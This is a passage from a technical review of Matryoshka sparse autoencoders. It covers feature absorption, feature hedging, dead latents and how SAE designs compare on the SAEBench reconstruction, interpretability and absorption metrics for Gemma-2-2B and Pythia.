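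In shorter runs of 200 million tokens, the team also varied the strength of the nesting. One variant weighted each prefix's error by the number of latents it added, so errors from the small prefixes counted less. With this variant in place, the language model predicted text about as well as with a BatchTopK SAE, but absorption increased and the SAE became worse at isolating unwanted concepts. Using three groups of latents instead of five had similar effects. Using ten groups reduced absorption slightly but considerably lowered loss recovered and automated interpretability scores. This pattern is better evidence that nesting causes the changes than a single comparison with BatchTopK would be.

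Another variant stopped the errors of larger prefixes from adjusting the latents of smaller ones. Absorption fell at low L0, but loss-recovered scores and the accuracy of classifying text from a few latents got worse. In a comment on the post by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, Nabeshima reported that the same change made later latents much less interpretable, for unclear reasons. The early latents therefore seem to work better when they also learn from the errors of the whole dictionary than when they train as a separate small SAE.

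BatchTopK does not require the active latents to be divided evenly among the groups. In Bussmann, Leask and Nanda's first SAE, which had 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, about 22 of the 32 active latents were among the first 2,304. During training, BatchTopK pools the activations from all groups across the batch and keeps only the largest, so whether one latent is active depends on the others. Once a fixed threshold replaces this pooling, each latent fires independently, so a researcher can keep a prefix and discard the rest.

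Peter and Søgaard studied this use on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. For comparison, they pruned ordinary TopK SAEs, keeping the latents with the highest mean squared activation. Matryoshka prefixes reconstructed better than the pruned SAEs at every size, but the pruned SAEs were more interpretable. They trained all the SAEs on only 50 million tokens, a tenth of what Bussmann and colleagues used.

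### Why a short prefix discourages absorption

The activation for "Lily" is $p + c$, where $p$ is a female-name direction and $c$ is a Lily direction, both of length one and at right angles. Under full absorption, the general latent does not activate on "Lily", so one fewer latent is active, and the full dictionary still reconstructs the activation perfectly.

When a prefix contains only the general latent, the tidy dictionary's prefix outputs $p$ and misses $c$, so its error is $\lVert c \rVert^2 = 1$. With absorption, the prefix outputs nothing, and the error rises to $\lVert p + c \rVert^2 = 2$.

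| On "Lily" | Active latents | Error of full dictionary | Error of prefix with the general latent only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Absorbed | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each prefix that contains the general latent but not the Lily latent adds this extra error of 1. If the general latent is among the first 2,048 in the Gemma SAE and the Lily latent is in the last group, there are four such prefixes, so absorption raises the loss by 4. Under BatchTopK, absorption then reduces the total loss only if the freed latent can lower the summed errors elsewhere by more than 4.

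This protection depends on which groups the general and specific latents fall in. If they are in the same group, no prefix separates them, and training encourages absorption as strongly as in an ordinary SAE. Random prefixes reduce this problem, but Nabeshima still considered absorption between neighbouring latents something to work on. The general latent also has to come first. In a comment on Nabeshima's post, Chanin described a parent feature that is present 30% of the time with strength 2 and a child that is present 15% of the time with strength 10. Omitting the parent adds an expected squared error of 1.2, while omitting the child adds 15, so the SAE might learn the child first and merge the parent into it. Chanin added that such cases might never arise in real language models.

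### Toy data and TinyStories

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree. A child feature could be active only when its parent was, and on average about 1.2 features were active at a time. They trained an ordinary ReLU SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents. Parent latents in the ordinary SAE stopped firing when a child feature was active, whereas those in the Matryoshka SAE kept firing. Each decoder direction in the Matryoshka SAE closely matched one true feature, with slight traces of others.

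Nabeshima's earlier version of the experiment gave the same result on most runs, but sometimes a latent, usually just one, got stuck and failed to learn its feature. The data were designed to produce absorption, so the experiment shows that nesting can prevent it under favorable conditions. *Tree SAE* (2026) cites a harder toy test by Costa and colleagues, in which features were correlated both within and between levels of the hierarchy. Neither BatchTopK nor Matryoshka SAEs could fully reconstruct those data.

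The next test used a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Nabeshima trained ordinary SAEs of several sizes to see how general latents changed as the dictionary grew. In an SAE with 300 latents, one fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. Its counterpart in an SAE with 1,000 latents often didn't fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which now had their own latents. Nabeshima then looked for the original latent in a Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary one, each with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 30. The Matryoshka SAE had a latent whose activations correlated with the original's at 0.98, as well as separate latents for Lily and Sue. The closest latent in the ordinary SAE fired only on variants of "she".

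This case was hand-picked, but Nabeshima also matched every latent in the small SAEs with its closest counterpart in the large ones. The average correlation was higher for Matryoshka SAEs at most places in the model, though not at the input to the first layer or the output of that layer's attention block. Some apparent absorption remained. The measure is also somewhat circular. A short prefix is trained much like a small SAE, so its latents should resemble a small SAE's latents whether or not either set matches the features the language model uses.

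It is less clear whether nesting reliably sorts latents from general to specific in larger models. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) examined latents linked to different criteria for judging a summary. If early latents are more general, the criteria should share more early latents than late ones. In the Gemma 3 SAEs, the overlap was not clearly lowest among the last latents, and the paper found "little evidence" for the expected order. The test is indirect, and each of the five bins in the analysis may mix several groups because Gemma Scope 2 does not report its prefix sizes. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) raises a related concern that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful features recur across training runs or L0 values.

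### Feature hedging

The slight traces of other features in the toy model persisted even when Nabeshima included every possible prefix in every batch. These traces suggested a flaw in the argument for nesting, which assumes that a small dictionary learns general features cleanly. Chanin found that an ordinary SAE with a single latent also mixed child features into the parent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) developed this finding into the main objection to Matryoshka SAEs. An SAE too narrow to give two correlated features a latent each can lower its error by blending them into one, which the paper calls feature hedging.

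The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a prefix has room for one latent, there is no bias term, and the child accompanies the parent half the time. The activation is then $p$ on half the tokens and $p + c$ on the other half. A latent with direction $p$ makes no error on the first half and an error of 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. If the direction tilts from $p$ towards $c$ by an angle $\theta$, and the latent's value is the projection of the activation onto it, the average error is

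$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sin^2\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \sin 2\theta\right)$$

This error is smallest, at 0.19, when $\tan 2\theta = 2$, which gives an angle of about 32 degrees. The latent still fires on every female name, but its direction points partly toward "Lily", and its value is 1.38 on "Lily" and 0.85 on "Mary". Nabeshima had noticed a milder form of this effect in the toy model, where parent latents tended to be slightly more active when their children were present.

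If the child accompanies the parent with probability $q$, the best angle satisfies $\tan 2\theta = 2q/(1-q)$. For $q = 0.2$, the child's share of the direction is 0.24 times the parent's. Chanin and colleagues trained a single-latent SAE on such data and found a ratio of about a quarter. Raising the L1 penalty did not help, because the child appears only when the parent does, so mixing it in does not make the latent fire more often. When the features were correlated but not hierarchical, a strong enough penalty could prevent the mixing. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative component of the other feature, which the penalty did not remove. In the tests with correlated features without a strict hierarchy, an SAE with two latents recovered both features correctly.

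Reconstruction error causes hedging, whereas the pressure for sparsity causes absorption. Hedging also gets worse as the dictionary narrows, while absorption gets worse as it widens. The short prefixes that protect general latents from absorption are therefore the most prone to hedging.

To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old latents had been carrying part of the features that the new ones learned, their decoder directions should shift along the new latents' directions. The hedging score was the size of this shift minus the shift along 64 random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, they tested widths from 128 to 65,536. The score never reached zero, and it was far higher at 4,096 latents and below, a range that includes the 2,048-latent prefix in Bussmann and colleagues' SAE. In one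 example, a new latent for style sheets in web pages removed a component from an older latent for the HTML attribute that links to them. Random directions are a weak control, since two training runs might differ more along directions that matter for reconstruction even without hedging, but the score's strong dependence on width is harder to explain that way.

The proposed remedy is to multiply each prefix's error by a weight $\beta_m$. Absorption subtracts child features from a parent latent's encoder and hedging adds them, so an intermediate weight might let the two cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner prefix gave a nearly perfect SAE. But Chanin and colleagues started training from the correct solution, so this result shows that training stays near that solution but not whether training would find it. When the children had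 different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them.

The researchers trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 32,768 latents and prefixes starting at 128, giving each prefix a constant fraction of the next larger prefix's weight. A fraction of about 0.75, which gives the smallest prefix a weight of 0.32, produced better results than ordinary Matryoshka or BatchTopK training on feature splitting and on two tests of how well latents capture and isolate concepts, while absorption stayed low. Higher fractions did better on a test of removing spurious correlations, but the researchers could not explain why.

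These results may not conflict with Bussmann and colleagues' finding that weighting the prefixes unequally made latents worse. Their rule, applied to their usual five groups, would give each prefix only about half the weight of the next, a much steeper reduction than 0.75. A prefix of 128 latents should also hedge more than one of 2,048, so the best weights may depend on the prefix sizes.

Replying to Chanin in the comments on the original post, Nabeshima questioned whether hedging is always an error. Suppose a parent has two mutually exclusive children, each present 40% of the time when the parent is. The activations then form three clusters that point in similar directions. A latent meaning "one of these three clusters is present" would be reasonable, and its direction would include some of each child. Nabeshima called this argument "sketchy" and thought the field had no good answer for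 how SAEs should behave in such cases. The argument may justify a blended latent as a description of the data, but a researcher who used that latent to change "female name" inside the model would also change "Lily" to some extent.

### Dead latents at low L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a more practical problem when they trained SAEs on synthetic data, using 4,096 latents and prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096. At an L0 of 15, less than half the true average of 34 active features, the number of dead latents rose in BatchTopK SAEs and especially in Matryoshka SAEs. Many of these latents still fired, but too rarely to be useful. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as a sign that training had settled into a poor solution.

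The standard auxiliary loss is badly suited to nesting because it targets only the error left by the full dictionary. A dead latent among the first 128 needs to reduce the much larger error left by those 128 latents alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore computed a separate auxiliary loss for each prefix, using only the dead latents that prefix adds. This improved the SAEs, especially at low L0, and reduced the number of dead latents without eliminating them. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) includes a Matryoshka auxiliary loss in its training recipe for Gemma 2 2B. Bussmann and colleagues used the standard loss, so the results for their sparsest SAEs, with an L0 of 20, may understate how well nested SAEs can perform.

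## The SAEBench comparison and its results on reconstruction and interpretability

Karvonen and colleagues trained all seven SAEBench designs with the same code and settings so that differences in training settings would not affect the comparison. The designs were ReLU, P-annealing, gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, and Matryoshka with the BatchTopK rule.

### The trained SAEs

The researchers trained each design at three widths (4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 latents) and six target L0 values (20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640). They did this for two language models, Google's Gemma-2-2B at layer 12 of 26 and the much smaller Pythia-160M at layer 8, for a total of 252 SAEs. They trained every SAE on the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to, using the same 500 million tokens from the Pile, a public text collection. The learning rate and batch size were also the same.

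SAEs outside the TopK family missed their target L0 by varying amounts. The densest ReLU SAE on Gemma ended with an L0 of 1,272, about twice the highest target. A comparison at "L0 of 80" therefore often includes SAEs whose L0 is only near 80.

Using one learning rate for every design keeps the comparison controlled, but some designs might do better with their own settings. The amount of training is less of a concern, because Karvonen and colleagues scored 16k TopK and ReLU SAEs at several points during training and found that most metrics had reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens. They caution that wider dictionaries may still gain from longer training.

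SAEBench bases its main conclusions on the 65k SAEs on Gemma, where the designs differ most clearly. Some of these differences do not appear on Pythia-160M.

### The beta and the retrained suite

SAEBench has appeared in two versions, and one finding from the first did not hold in the second. The beta of 10 December 2024 compared newly trained ReLU and TopK SAEs with JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, an existing public collection for Gemma 2. Karvonen and colleagues warned that the Gemma Scope SAEs were not directly comparable, because they had been trained on different data and for much longer. For the March 2025 paper, they trained a new suite with standardised settings, improved the ReLU training recipe, and added Matryoshka SAEs. Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the scores, lists the two suites as "Dec 24" and "Jan 25".

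ReLU SAEs had less feature absorption than the newer designs in the SAEBench beta but the most in the retrained suite, so claims about ReLU SAEs that cite SAEBench need to include the date of the results. Karvonen and colleagues think the beta result came from the large share of dead latents in its ReLU SAEs, presumably because dead latents cannot absorb anything.

The SAEBench paper shares two authors, Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda, with Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka paper, which also uses baseline SAEs and evaluation code from SAEBench. Any agreement between the two papers about Matryoshka SAEs therefore adds little evidence. But the shared authorship gives no obvious reason to favour Matryoshka over most of its competitors, because Nanda also co-wrote the papers on gated, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs, and Karvonen was first author of the one on P-annealing.

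Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), a separate team, offer a better check in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, following SAEBench's settings but using FineWeb, a different collection of web text. They also used the same training library, so a flaw in that code would affect both sets of results.

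### Eight metrics and no total score

| Group | Metric | What the test involves |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | Feeding the SAE's output back into the language model and measuring how well it still predicts text |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | Having a language model describe a latent, then predict where it fires |
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | Classifying texts, for example by language or profession, from a single latent |
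| Concept detection | Feature absorption | Measuring how much of a first-letter feature other latents have taken over from the main one |
| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removing latents for one concept, such as gender, from a classifier that confuses it with profession |
| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removing latents for one class and checking that only that class's classifier gets worse |
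| Disentanglement | RAVEL | Changing one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving its language alone |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | Suppressing latents linked to hazardous biology and checking that other knowledge survives |

Matryoshka SAEs lead on five of the eight metrics in the paper: absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL, but the release's online summary describes them as "near best" on sparse probing. ReLU SAEs do worst on loss recovered, absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL.

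Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine the eight metrics into one score. People use SAEs for different purposes, and someone who wants readable latents has little reason to care about unlearning. The metrics also have different scales and amounts of noise, so any set of weights would be arbitrary and would hide trade-offs. For example, loss recovered differs by 0.003 and SCR by 0.172 between Ghosh and colleagues' BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with 65k latents and an L0 of 80. SCR would largely determine a plain average simply because its scores are more spread out.

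Two of the eight metrics, loss recovered and automated interpretability, do not need labelled concepts. The other six can test only the features that someone has prepared data for, which are a small fraction of the features in a dictionary.

### Reading a loss-recovered score

Loss recovered is 100% when the SAE's output leaves the language model's predictions as good as before, and 0% when it does as much damage as replacing the activation with zeros. The SAEBench paper presents its scores mainly as charts. Exact figures for three of the designs come from Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, who ran SAEBench's own ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs through its evaluation again. Their numbers imply that zeroing layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B raises the loss by about 9.5. The TopK SAE with 16k latents and an L0 of 80 raises it by 0.125, so its score is

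$$1 - \frac{0.125}{9.5} \approx 98.7\%$$

A rise of 0.125 means that the model gives the correct next token about 12% less probability, as a geometric average over tokens. The 4k JumpReLU SAE with a target L0 of 20 has a slightly lower score, 94.6%, but a much larger rise of 0.516, which means about 40% less probability on the correct token.

The scale is both compressed and coarse, because SAEBench runs Gemma at reduced numerical precision. Yin and colleagues note that the measured rise in loss therefore moves in steps of 1/64. One step is about 0.16 percentage points of loss recovered, so the benchmark cannot detect smaller differences between two designs.

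SAEBench also includes a principal component analysis baseline, which just re-expresses the activation along new axes. It reconstructs the activation perfectly, but needs roughly as many components as the activation has dimensions (2,304 for Gemma-2-2B).

### The reconstruction ranking

For L0 below 100, Karvonen and colleagues rank the designs, from best to worst, as BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, the gaps shrink until the first five perform about equally, while P-annealing and ReLU still perform worse.

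The table shows how large some of these gaps are in Yin and colleagues' results for Gemma-2-2B at the target L0 of 80. A latent counts as alive if it fired at least once on about 4.1 million tokens of test text.

| Width | Design | Actual L0 | Squared error | Rise in model's loss | Loss recovered | Latents alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | ReLU | 85 | 2.547 | 0.469 | 95.1% | 78.6% |
| 4k | JumpReLU | 84 | 2.004 | 0.188 | 98.0% | 99.6% |
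| 4k | TopK | 80 | 2.067 | 0.219 | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| 16k | ReLU | 111 | 2.006 | 0.250 | 97.4% | 77.7% |
| 16k | JumpReLU | 86 | 1.634 | 0.125 | 98.7% | 89.5% |
| 16k | TopK | 80 | 1.664 | 0.125 | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| 65k | ReLU | 127 | 1.664 | 0.156 | 98.4% | 71.8% |
| 65k | JumpReLU | 86 | 1.418 | 0.094 | 99.0% | 66.8% |
| 65k | TopK | 80 | 1.416 | 0.094 | 99.0% | 89.8% |

ReLU clearly ranks last. At a width of 4k, where the three L0 values nearly match, it damages the language model's predictions more than twice as much as either of the other two. At 65k, it has 18% more squared error than TopK despite using 59% more active latents.

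The results for JumpReLU and TopK are much closer. JumpReLU's slightly higher L0 gives it a small advantage, which interpolating between the TopK SAEs at L0 of 80 and 160 corrects for. JumpReLU's squared error is then about 2% lower than TopK's at 4k latents, equal at 16k and about 2% higher at 65k. The 65k result is consistent with SAEBench's ranking but differs from the result in *Jumping Ahead*, where JumpReLU did at least as well as TopK with about 131,000 latents.

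Dead latents may be one reason for the difference. A third of the latents in the 65k JumpReLU SAE never fired in the test, leaving about 43,800 in use, compared with 58,900 for TopK. Few latents died in the original JumpReLU experiments, but those SAEs were trained on 8 billion tokens with settings chosen for JumpReLU. Here JumpReLU comes close to TopK with a quarter fewer working latents, so its ranking may partly reflect shared settings that suit it less well.

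Some of the convergence at higher L0 comes from rounding in the metric. At a width of 65k, JumpReLU and TopK raise the model's loss by identical amounts at every L0 target from 80 to 640. At 640, the rise is 0.016 for both, which is a single rounding step, so the metric cannot show any smaller difference between them.

Yin and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps explain ReLU's deficit. They replaced the activation function in the finished SAEs with a trainable curve, a ratio of two polynomials shared by all latents, then trained for about 20 million more tokens at the same L0. The error of the 4k ReLU SAE in the table fell from 2.547 to 2.150, most of the way to TopK's 2.067. In a control on Pythia-160M, the same extra training with the ReLU left in place lowered the error only from 2.60 to 2.54, while the trainable curve lowered it to 1.69. The ReLU function itself, rather than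 too little training, therefore seems to cause most of the deficit. On Pythia, the trainable curve started as a plain ReLU and developed a smooth jump near zero, much like JumpReLU's built-in threshold.

### What nesting costs in reconstruction

The extra demands of nesting should reduce reconstruction accuracy somewhat. In Bussmann and colleagues' experiments with 65k latents and an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs explained 70% of the variance in Gemma's activations and BatchTopK SAEs explained 72%. Matryoshka SAEs therefore left about 7% more variance unexplained (30% against 28%).

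Matryoshka's disadvantage is smaller when measured by the language model's loss. At higher L0 the two designs were comparable on this measure, even though Matryoshka still explained slightly less variance. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that Matryoshka latents may capture more of what the language model uses, so that the extra error falls in directions that matter less. This is possible, but the evidence is thin, because loss recovered levels off for all the good designs as L0 rises, which could hide a real difference in quality.

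Ghosh and colleagues found a similarly small disadvantage for Matryoshka in their own SAEs. With 65k latents and an L0 of about 80, BatchTopK and JumpReLU both recovered 99.0% of the loss and Matryoshka recovered 98.7%. At an L0 of about 160, all three recovered 99.2%. With 16k latents, Matryoshka trailed BatchTopK at both sparsity levels by 0.1 percentage points, the smallest difference the rounded figures can show. ReLU was well behind, recovering 96.4% with 16k latents and an L0 of 84.

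BatchTopK and JumpReLU also tied in all four of these settings, although JumpReLU used slightly more active latents. The upper half of the SAEBench ranking is therefore little help in choosing a design, especially since the order changes on other metrics. Gated SAEs, for example, reconstruct better than P-annealing SAEs but have more absorption. Matryoshka's fifth place matters mainly as a tradeoff for its better results on absorption and disentanglement, and for most uses the loss is small.

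### How the automated interpretability score works

A dictionary with 65,536 latents is too large for people to read through, so SAEBench uses GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to interpret a sample of 1,000 latents that are not dead. In the first stage, the model receives passages on which a latent fires, with the firing tokens marked, and writes a short description of the latent. Some passages are the ones with the highest activation values. The rest are drawn at random, with more weight on stronger activations, so that the description is not based only on the extremes.

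In the second stage, the model gets the latent's description and 14 unmarked passages in shuffled order, and predicts which passages activate the latent. Two are top-activating passages, two come from the weighted draw, and ten are random text. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over latents.

This mixture inflates the scores. A judge that predicted no firing anywhere would usually get the ten random passages right and score 10/14, or 0.71. Most SAEs that people would use score between 0.75 and 0.85, or about 10.5 to 12 correct answers out of 14.

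The test measures whether a description predicts where a latent fires, but not what the latent does inside the language model or whether the description would help anyone study the model.

### How far the score separates the designs

The score differs only slightly between designs. Bussmann and colleagues found Matryoshka latents about as interpretable as BatchTopK latents and more interpretable than those of many other designs. Karvonen and colleagues write that TopK, BatchTopK, P-annealing, gated and JumpReLU SAEs are often hard to tell apart across SAEBench's metrics.

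The SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens give exact scores for four designs:

| Design | 16k, L0 near 80 | 16k, L0 near 160 | 65k, L0 near 80 | 65k, L0 near 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.849 | 0.802 | 0.844 (L0 of 107) | 0.798 (L0 of 220) |
| BatchTopK | 0.821 | 0.800 | 0.831 | 0.792 |
| JumpReLU | 0.822 | 0.775 | 0.813 | 0.755 |
| Matryoshka | 0.849 | 0.827 | 0.820 | 0.817 |

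Matryoshka is first or tied for first in three of the four columns. The largest gap in any column is 0.062, which is less than one passage out of 14. ReLU, which reconstructs worst, ties for first in one column and leads another, even though its L0 there is well above the others'. Good reconstruction evidently does not guarantee latents that are easier to describe.

These gaps are also hard to trust individually because each cell is a single SAE. When Ghosh and colleagues trained the 65k JumpReLU SAE with an L0 near 80 on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens, its scores were 0.809, 0.835, 0.825 and 0.813. The scores showed no trend as the data increased, and they varied by about as much as many of the differences between designs.

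Sparsity has a more consistent effect. Every design in the table scores higher on interpretability near an L0 of 80 than near 160, although the difference is negligible for the 65k Matryoshka SAE. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found the same tendency on Gemma-2-2B, where TopK, BatchTopK and ReLU SAEs scored best at low L0. Comparing two designs at different L0 values can therefore produce an interpretability gap that comes from sparsity rather than from the designs.

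A different test, *CE-Bench* (2025), scored 36 of SAEBench's 65k SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and placed TopK and P-annealing highest, in close agreement with SAEBench. *CE-Bench* treats SAEBench's scores as its ground truth, so this agreement provides less support than an independent test would. It also left out Matryoshka SAEs, for which it had no SAEBench scores, so it cannot show whether nesting makes latents easier to interpret.

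The score distinguishes SAEs from cruder methods. In SAEBench's tests, Gemma Scope latents were far more interpretable than individual neurons, principal components or raw entries of the residual stream. The score is much less sensitive to whether the language model has learned anything. Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy with random, untrained weights, and the SAEs from the trained model scored only slightly higher. An untrained model has no learned concepts, but the latents of an SAE trained on it can still fire on easily described patterns in the text, which raises the score.

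The averaging is also a problem because it counts every sampled latent equally. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how much of the total activation on each input comes from a few latents, across hundreds of SAEs that included SAEBench's. The ten latents that fire most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation, and more than 30% in some SAEs. The latents that contributed most were systematically less interpretable than the rest. A random sample of 1,000 latents from a 65k dictionary will usually include none of the top ten, so the SAEBench score barely reflects them, even though anyone who uses the SAE to explain a particular output will encounter them constantly.

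Zhang and Wang found that sparser SAEs tend to concentrate more of their activation in a few latents. This held for 17 of 18 combinations of width and design on GPT-2 small. Lowering L0 may therefore make the average latent easier to describe while shifting more of the reconstruction onto latents that are harder to describe.

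## Feature absorption and splitting

Automated interpretability scores are unlikely to catch absorption. If a latent fires on nearly every word starting with S but not on "short", a judge will still describe it as "words starting with S", and a test of 14 passages will rarely include the exception. Finding such gaps requires a feature whose correct value is known for every token, such as the token's first letter.

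### What happened to "short"

The case of "short" comes from Chanin and colleagues, who studied a public SAE with 16k latents and an L0 of 59 on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One of its latents detects words that start with S, and its F1 score is 0.81. F1 combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of S-words it catches), and a perfect detector scores 1.

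The "starts with S" latent does not fire on the word "short", but a latent for that word does. The "short" latent overlaps with the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as much as the S latent does. But it fires about five times as strongly as the S latent does when active, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

The language model uses that contribution. When researchers prompted it for the first letter of "short", switching off the "short" latent hurt the answer far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, switching off the latent had no significant effect. The SAE therefore contained the spelling information, but in a latent that a researcher looking for spelling features would have no reason to inspect.

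### The first-letter test step by step

Karvonen and colleagues turned this into a score that SAEBench can compute for any SAE. They take the tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, with an optional leading space, and set aside a fifth for testing. They use the rest to train a probe for each letter, a linear classifier that predicts from the model's activation whether the token starts with that letter. The probe's direction, $w$, is the reference for how the model represents the letter.

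Next, the SAE's main latents for the letter are found using k-sparse probing, which trains a classifier on only the $k$ most relevant latents. The best single latent is always a main latent. Another latent also counts if adding it raises F1 by more than 0.03, and the search can go up to ten latents. This allows for harmless splitting, such as separate latents for capital L and lower-case l. In that case, Chanin and colleagues found that the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01. They report that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 works well. The number of main latents per letter also measures feature splitting.

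The test then compares three quantities on each held-out token:

$$P = x \cdot w, \qquad M = \sum_{i \in \text{main}} f_i\, d_i \cdot w, \qquad A = \sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} f_i\, d_i \cdot w$$

$P$ is the amount of the letter's direction in the model's activation $x$. $M$ is the amount that the main latents supply, and $A$ is the amount that absorbing latents supply, where $f_i$ is a latent's activation value and $d_i$ its decoder direction. In the final version of SAEBench, any other latent with a positive contribution counts as absorbing. If the probe classifies the token correctly and $M$ is less than $P$, the token's score is

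$$\text{absorption} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

If $M$ is at least as large as $P$, the score is 0. The metric excludes tokens that the probe misclassifies, because a missed feature can't be attributed to the SAE when the probe can't find it either.

Suppose $P$ is 5 on some token, the main latents contribute 3 and absorbing latents contribute 1. The score is $1/(1+3) = 0.25$. The remaining 1 is reconstruction error, which doesn't affect the score. If the main latents were inactive and another latent contributed 4, the score would be 1. If the main latents contributed the full 5, the score would be 0 regardless of what other latents contributed.

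An SAE's absorption score is the average over all the tokens that the probe classifies correctly. SAEBench's charts plot one minus this score so that higher is better, as on its other metrics. The beta release plotted the score itself, so lower was better.

### Three versions of the metric

The direction of the axis changed, and so did the metric itself. Published absorption figures come from three versions of the metric, which can give very different results for the same token.

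| Version | Condition on the main latents | What counts as absorbing | Score for a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues | All silent | One latent with cosine similarity to the probe above 0.025, whose effect on the model's answer exceeds every other latent's by at least 1.0 | 0 or 1 |
| SAEBench beta, December 2024 | Fail to classify the token | One latent with cosine similarity of at least 0.025 that supplies at least 40% of $P$ | 0 or 1 |
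| SAEBench final, March 2025 | Supply less than $P$ | Any number of latents with positive contributions | Any fraction from 0 to 1 |

The original version of the metric provides the strongest evidence because it checks that the language model uses the absorbing latent. But it stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will give its answer, so changing the original token has little effect. SAEBench replaced the causal check with projections onto the probe so that the metric would work at every layer.

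Chanin and colleagues also expected their version to underestimate absorption, because it misses main latents that fire weakly and absorption shared among several latents. They had seen weak firing in a toy model where the parent feature's strength varied slightly. The parent's latent fired at 1.00 when the parent appeared alone, but at 0.22 when the child feature was also present. Karvonen and colleagues found that in some real SAEs most cases of absorption were partial, shared or both, so the final version uses a fraction.

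The token with contributions of 3 and 1 scores 0.25 in the final version. It scores 0 in both earlier ones because its main latents are active and the absorbing latents supply only 20% of $P$, half of what the beta required.

The final version also has a weakness, because it sets no minimum overlap with the probe and no limit on the number of absorbing latents. Twenty latents that each contribute 0.05 produce the same score as one that contributes 1, though the twenty may have nothing to do with spelling and overlap with the probe only by chance. The final score therefore measures how much of the letter's representation lies outside the main latents. Absorption is one cause of that, but an SAE that spreads a letter over many latents will also score badly.

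### Matryoshka against BatchTopK

Bussmann and colleagues report the clearest figures, for SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 65k latents and an L0 of 40. Matryoshka SAEs had an absorption rate of 0.05 and needed about one latent per letter, while BatchTopK SAEs had a rate of 0.49 and needed about three.

Bussmann and colleagues do not state their thresholds, but the figures probably come from the beta metric, because the paper cites the December 2024 release and describes main latents that "fail to activate" while token-specific latents fire instead. If so, the BatchTopK SAE's main latents missed about half of the tokens that the probe classified correctly, and on each of these another latent supplied at least 40% of the letter's direction. With Matryoshka this happened on about one token in twenty. These rates are not directly comparable with scores from the metric's final version, which gives partial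 credit and counts much smaller contributions.

The absorption count depends partly on the splitting count. If a specific latent takes over enough tokens to raise F1 by more than 0.03, the test classifies it as a main latent and stops counting its contribution as absorption. A design could therefore reduce its measured absorption by splitting more. This cannot explain Matryoshka's result, since it did better on both counts. BatchTopK had a high absorption rate even with three latents per letter available to detect each token.

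Matryoshka also leads in the final SAEBench results, so its lead does not depend on the beta's thresholds. Karvonen and colleagues report a 30–40% advantage for Matryoshka on absorption and spurious correlation removal, the two metrics they say distinguish the designs most clearly.

### The other designs

Among the other designs in the final results, P-annealing SAEs consistently had less absorption than gated SAEs, and ReLU SAEs had the most. The other differences among the non-nested designs were smaller.

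The sparsity penalties may explain this order, though nobody has tested this directly. Under an L1 penalty, every small reduction in the general latent's value lowers the loss, so training can move gradually towards absorption. A penalty on the number of active latents falls only when the general latent reaches zero. ReLU SAEs apply the L1 penalty to their output values and gated SAEs apply it to their gate scores, while P-annealing ends with a penalty close to a count. The final metric also detects the partial absorption that an L1 penalty encourages.

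Removing the L1 penalty does not prevent absorption, as BatchTopK's rate of 0.49 shows. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a toy model with 12 features, one of which appeared only alongside another. A BatchTopK SAE with $k = 2$ learned a clear absorption pattern for that pair.

The metric may also partly explain why ReLU SAEs rank last. They tend to have many weak activations, and the metric's final version counts each one that happens to point slightly towards the probe. A score that required a minimum overlap with the probe would show how much of ReLU's disadvantage comes from real absorption.

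### Directions that latents share

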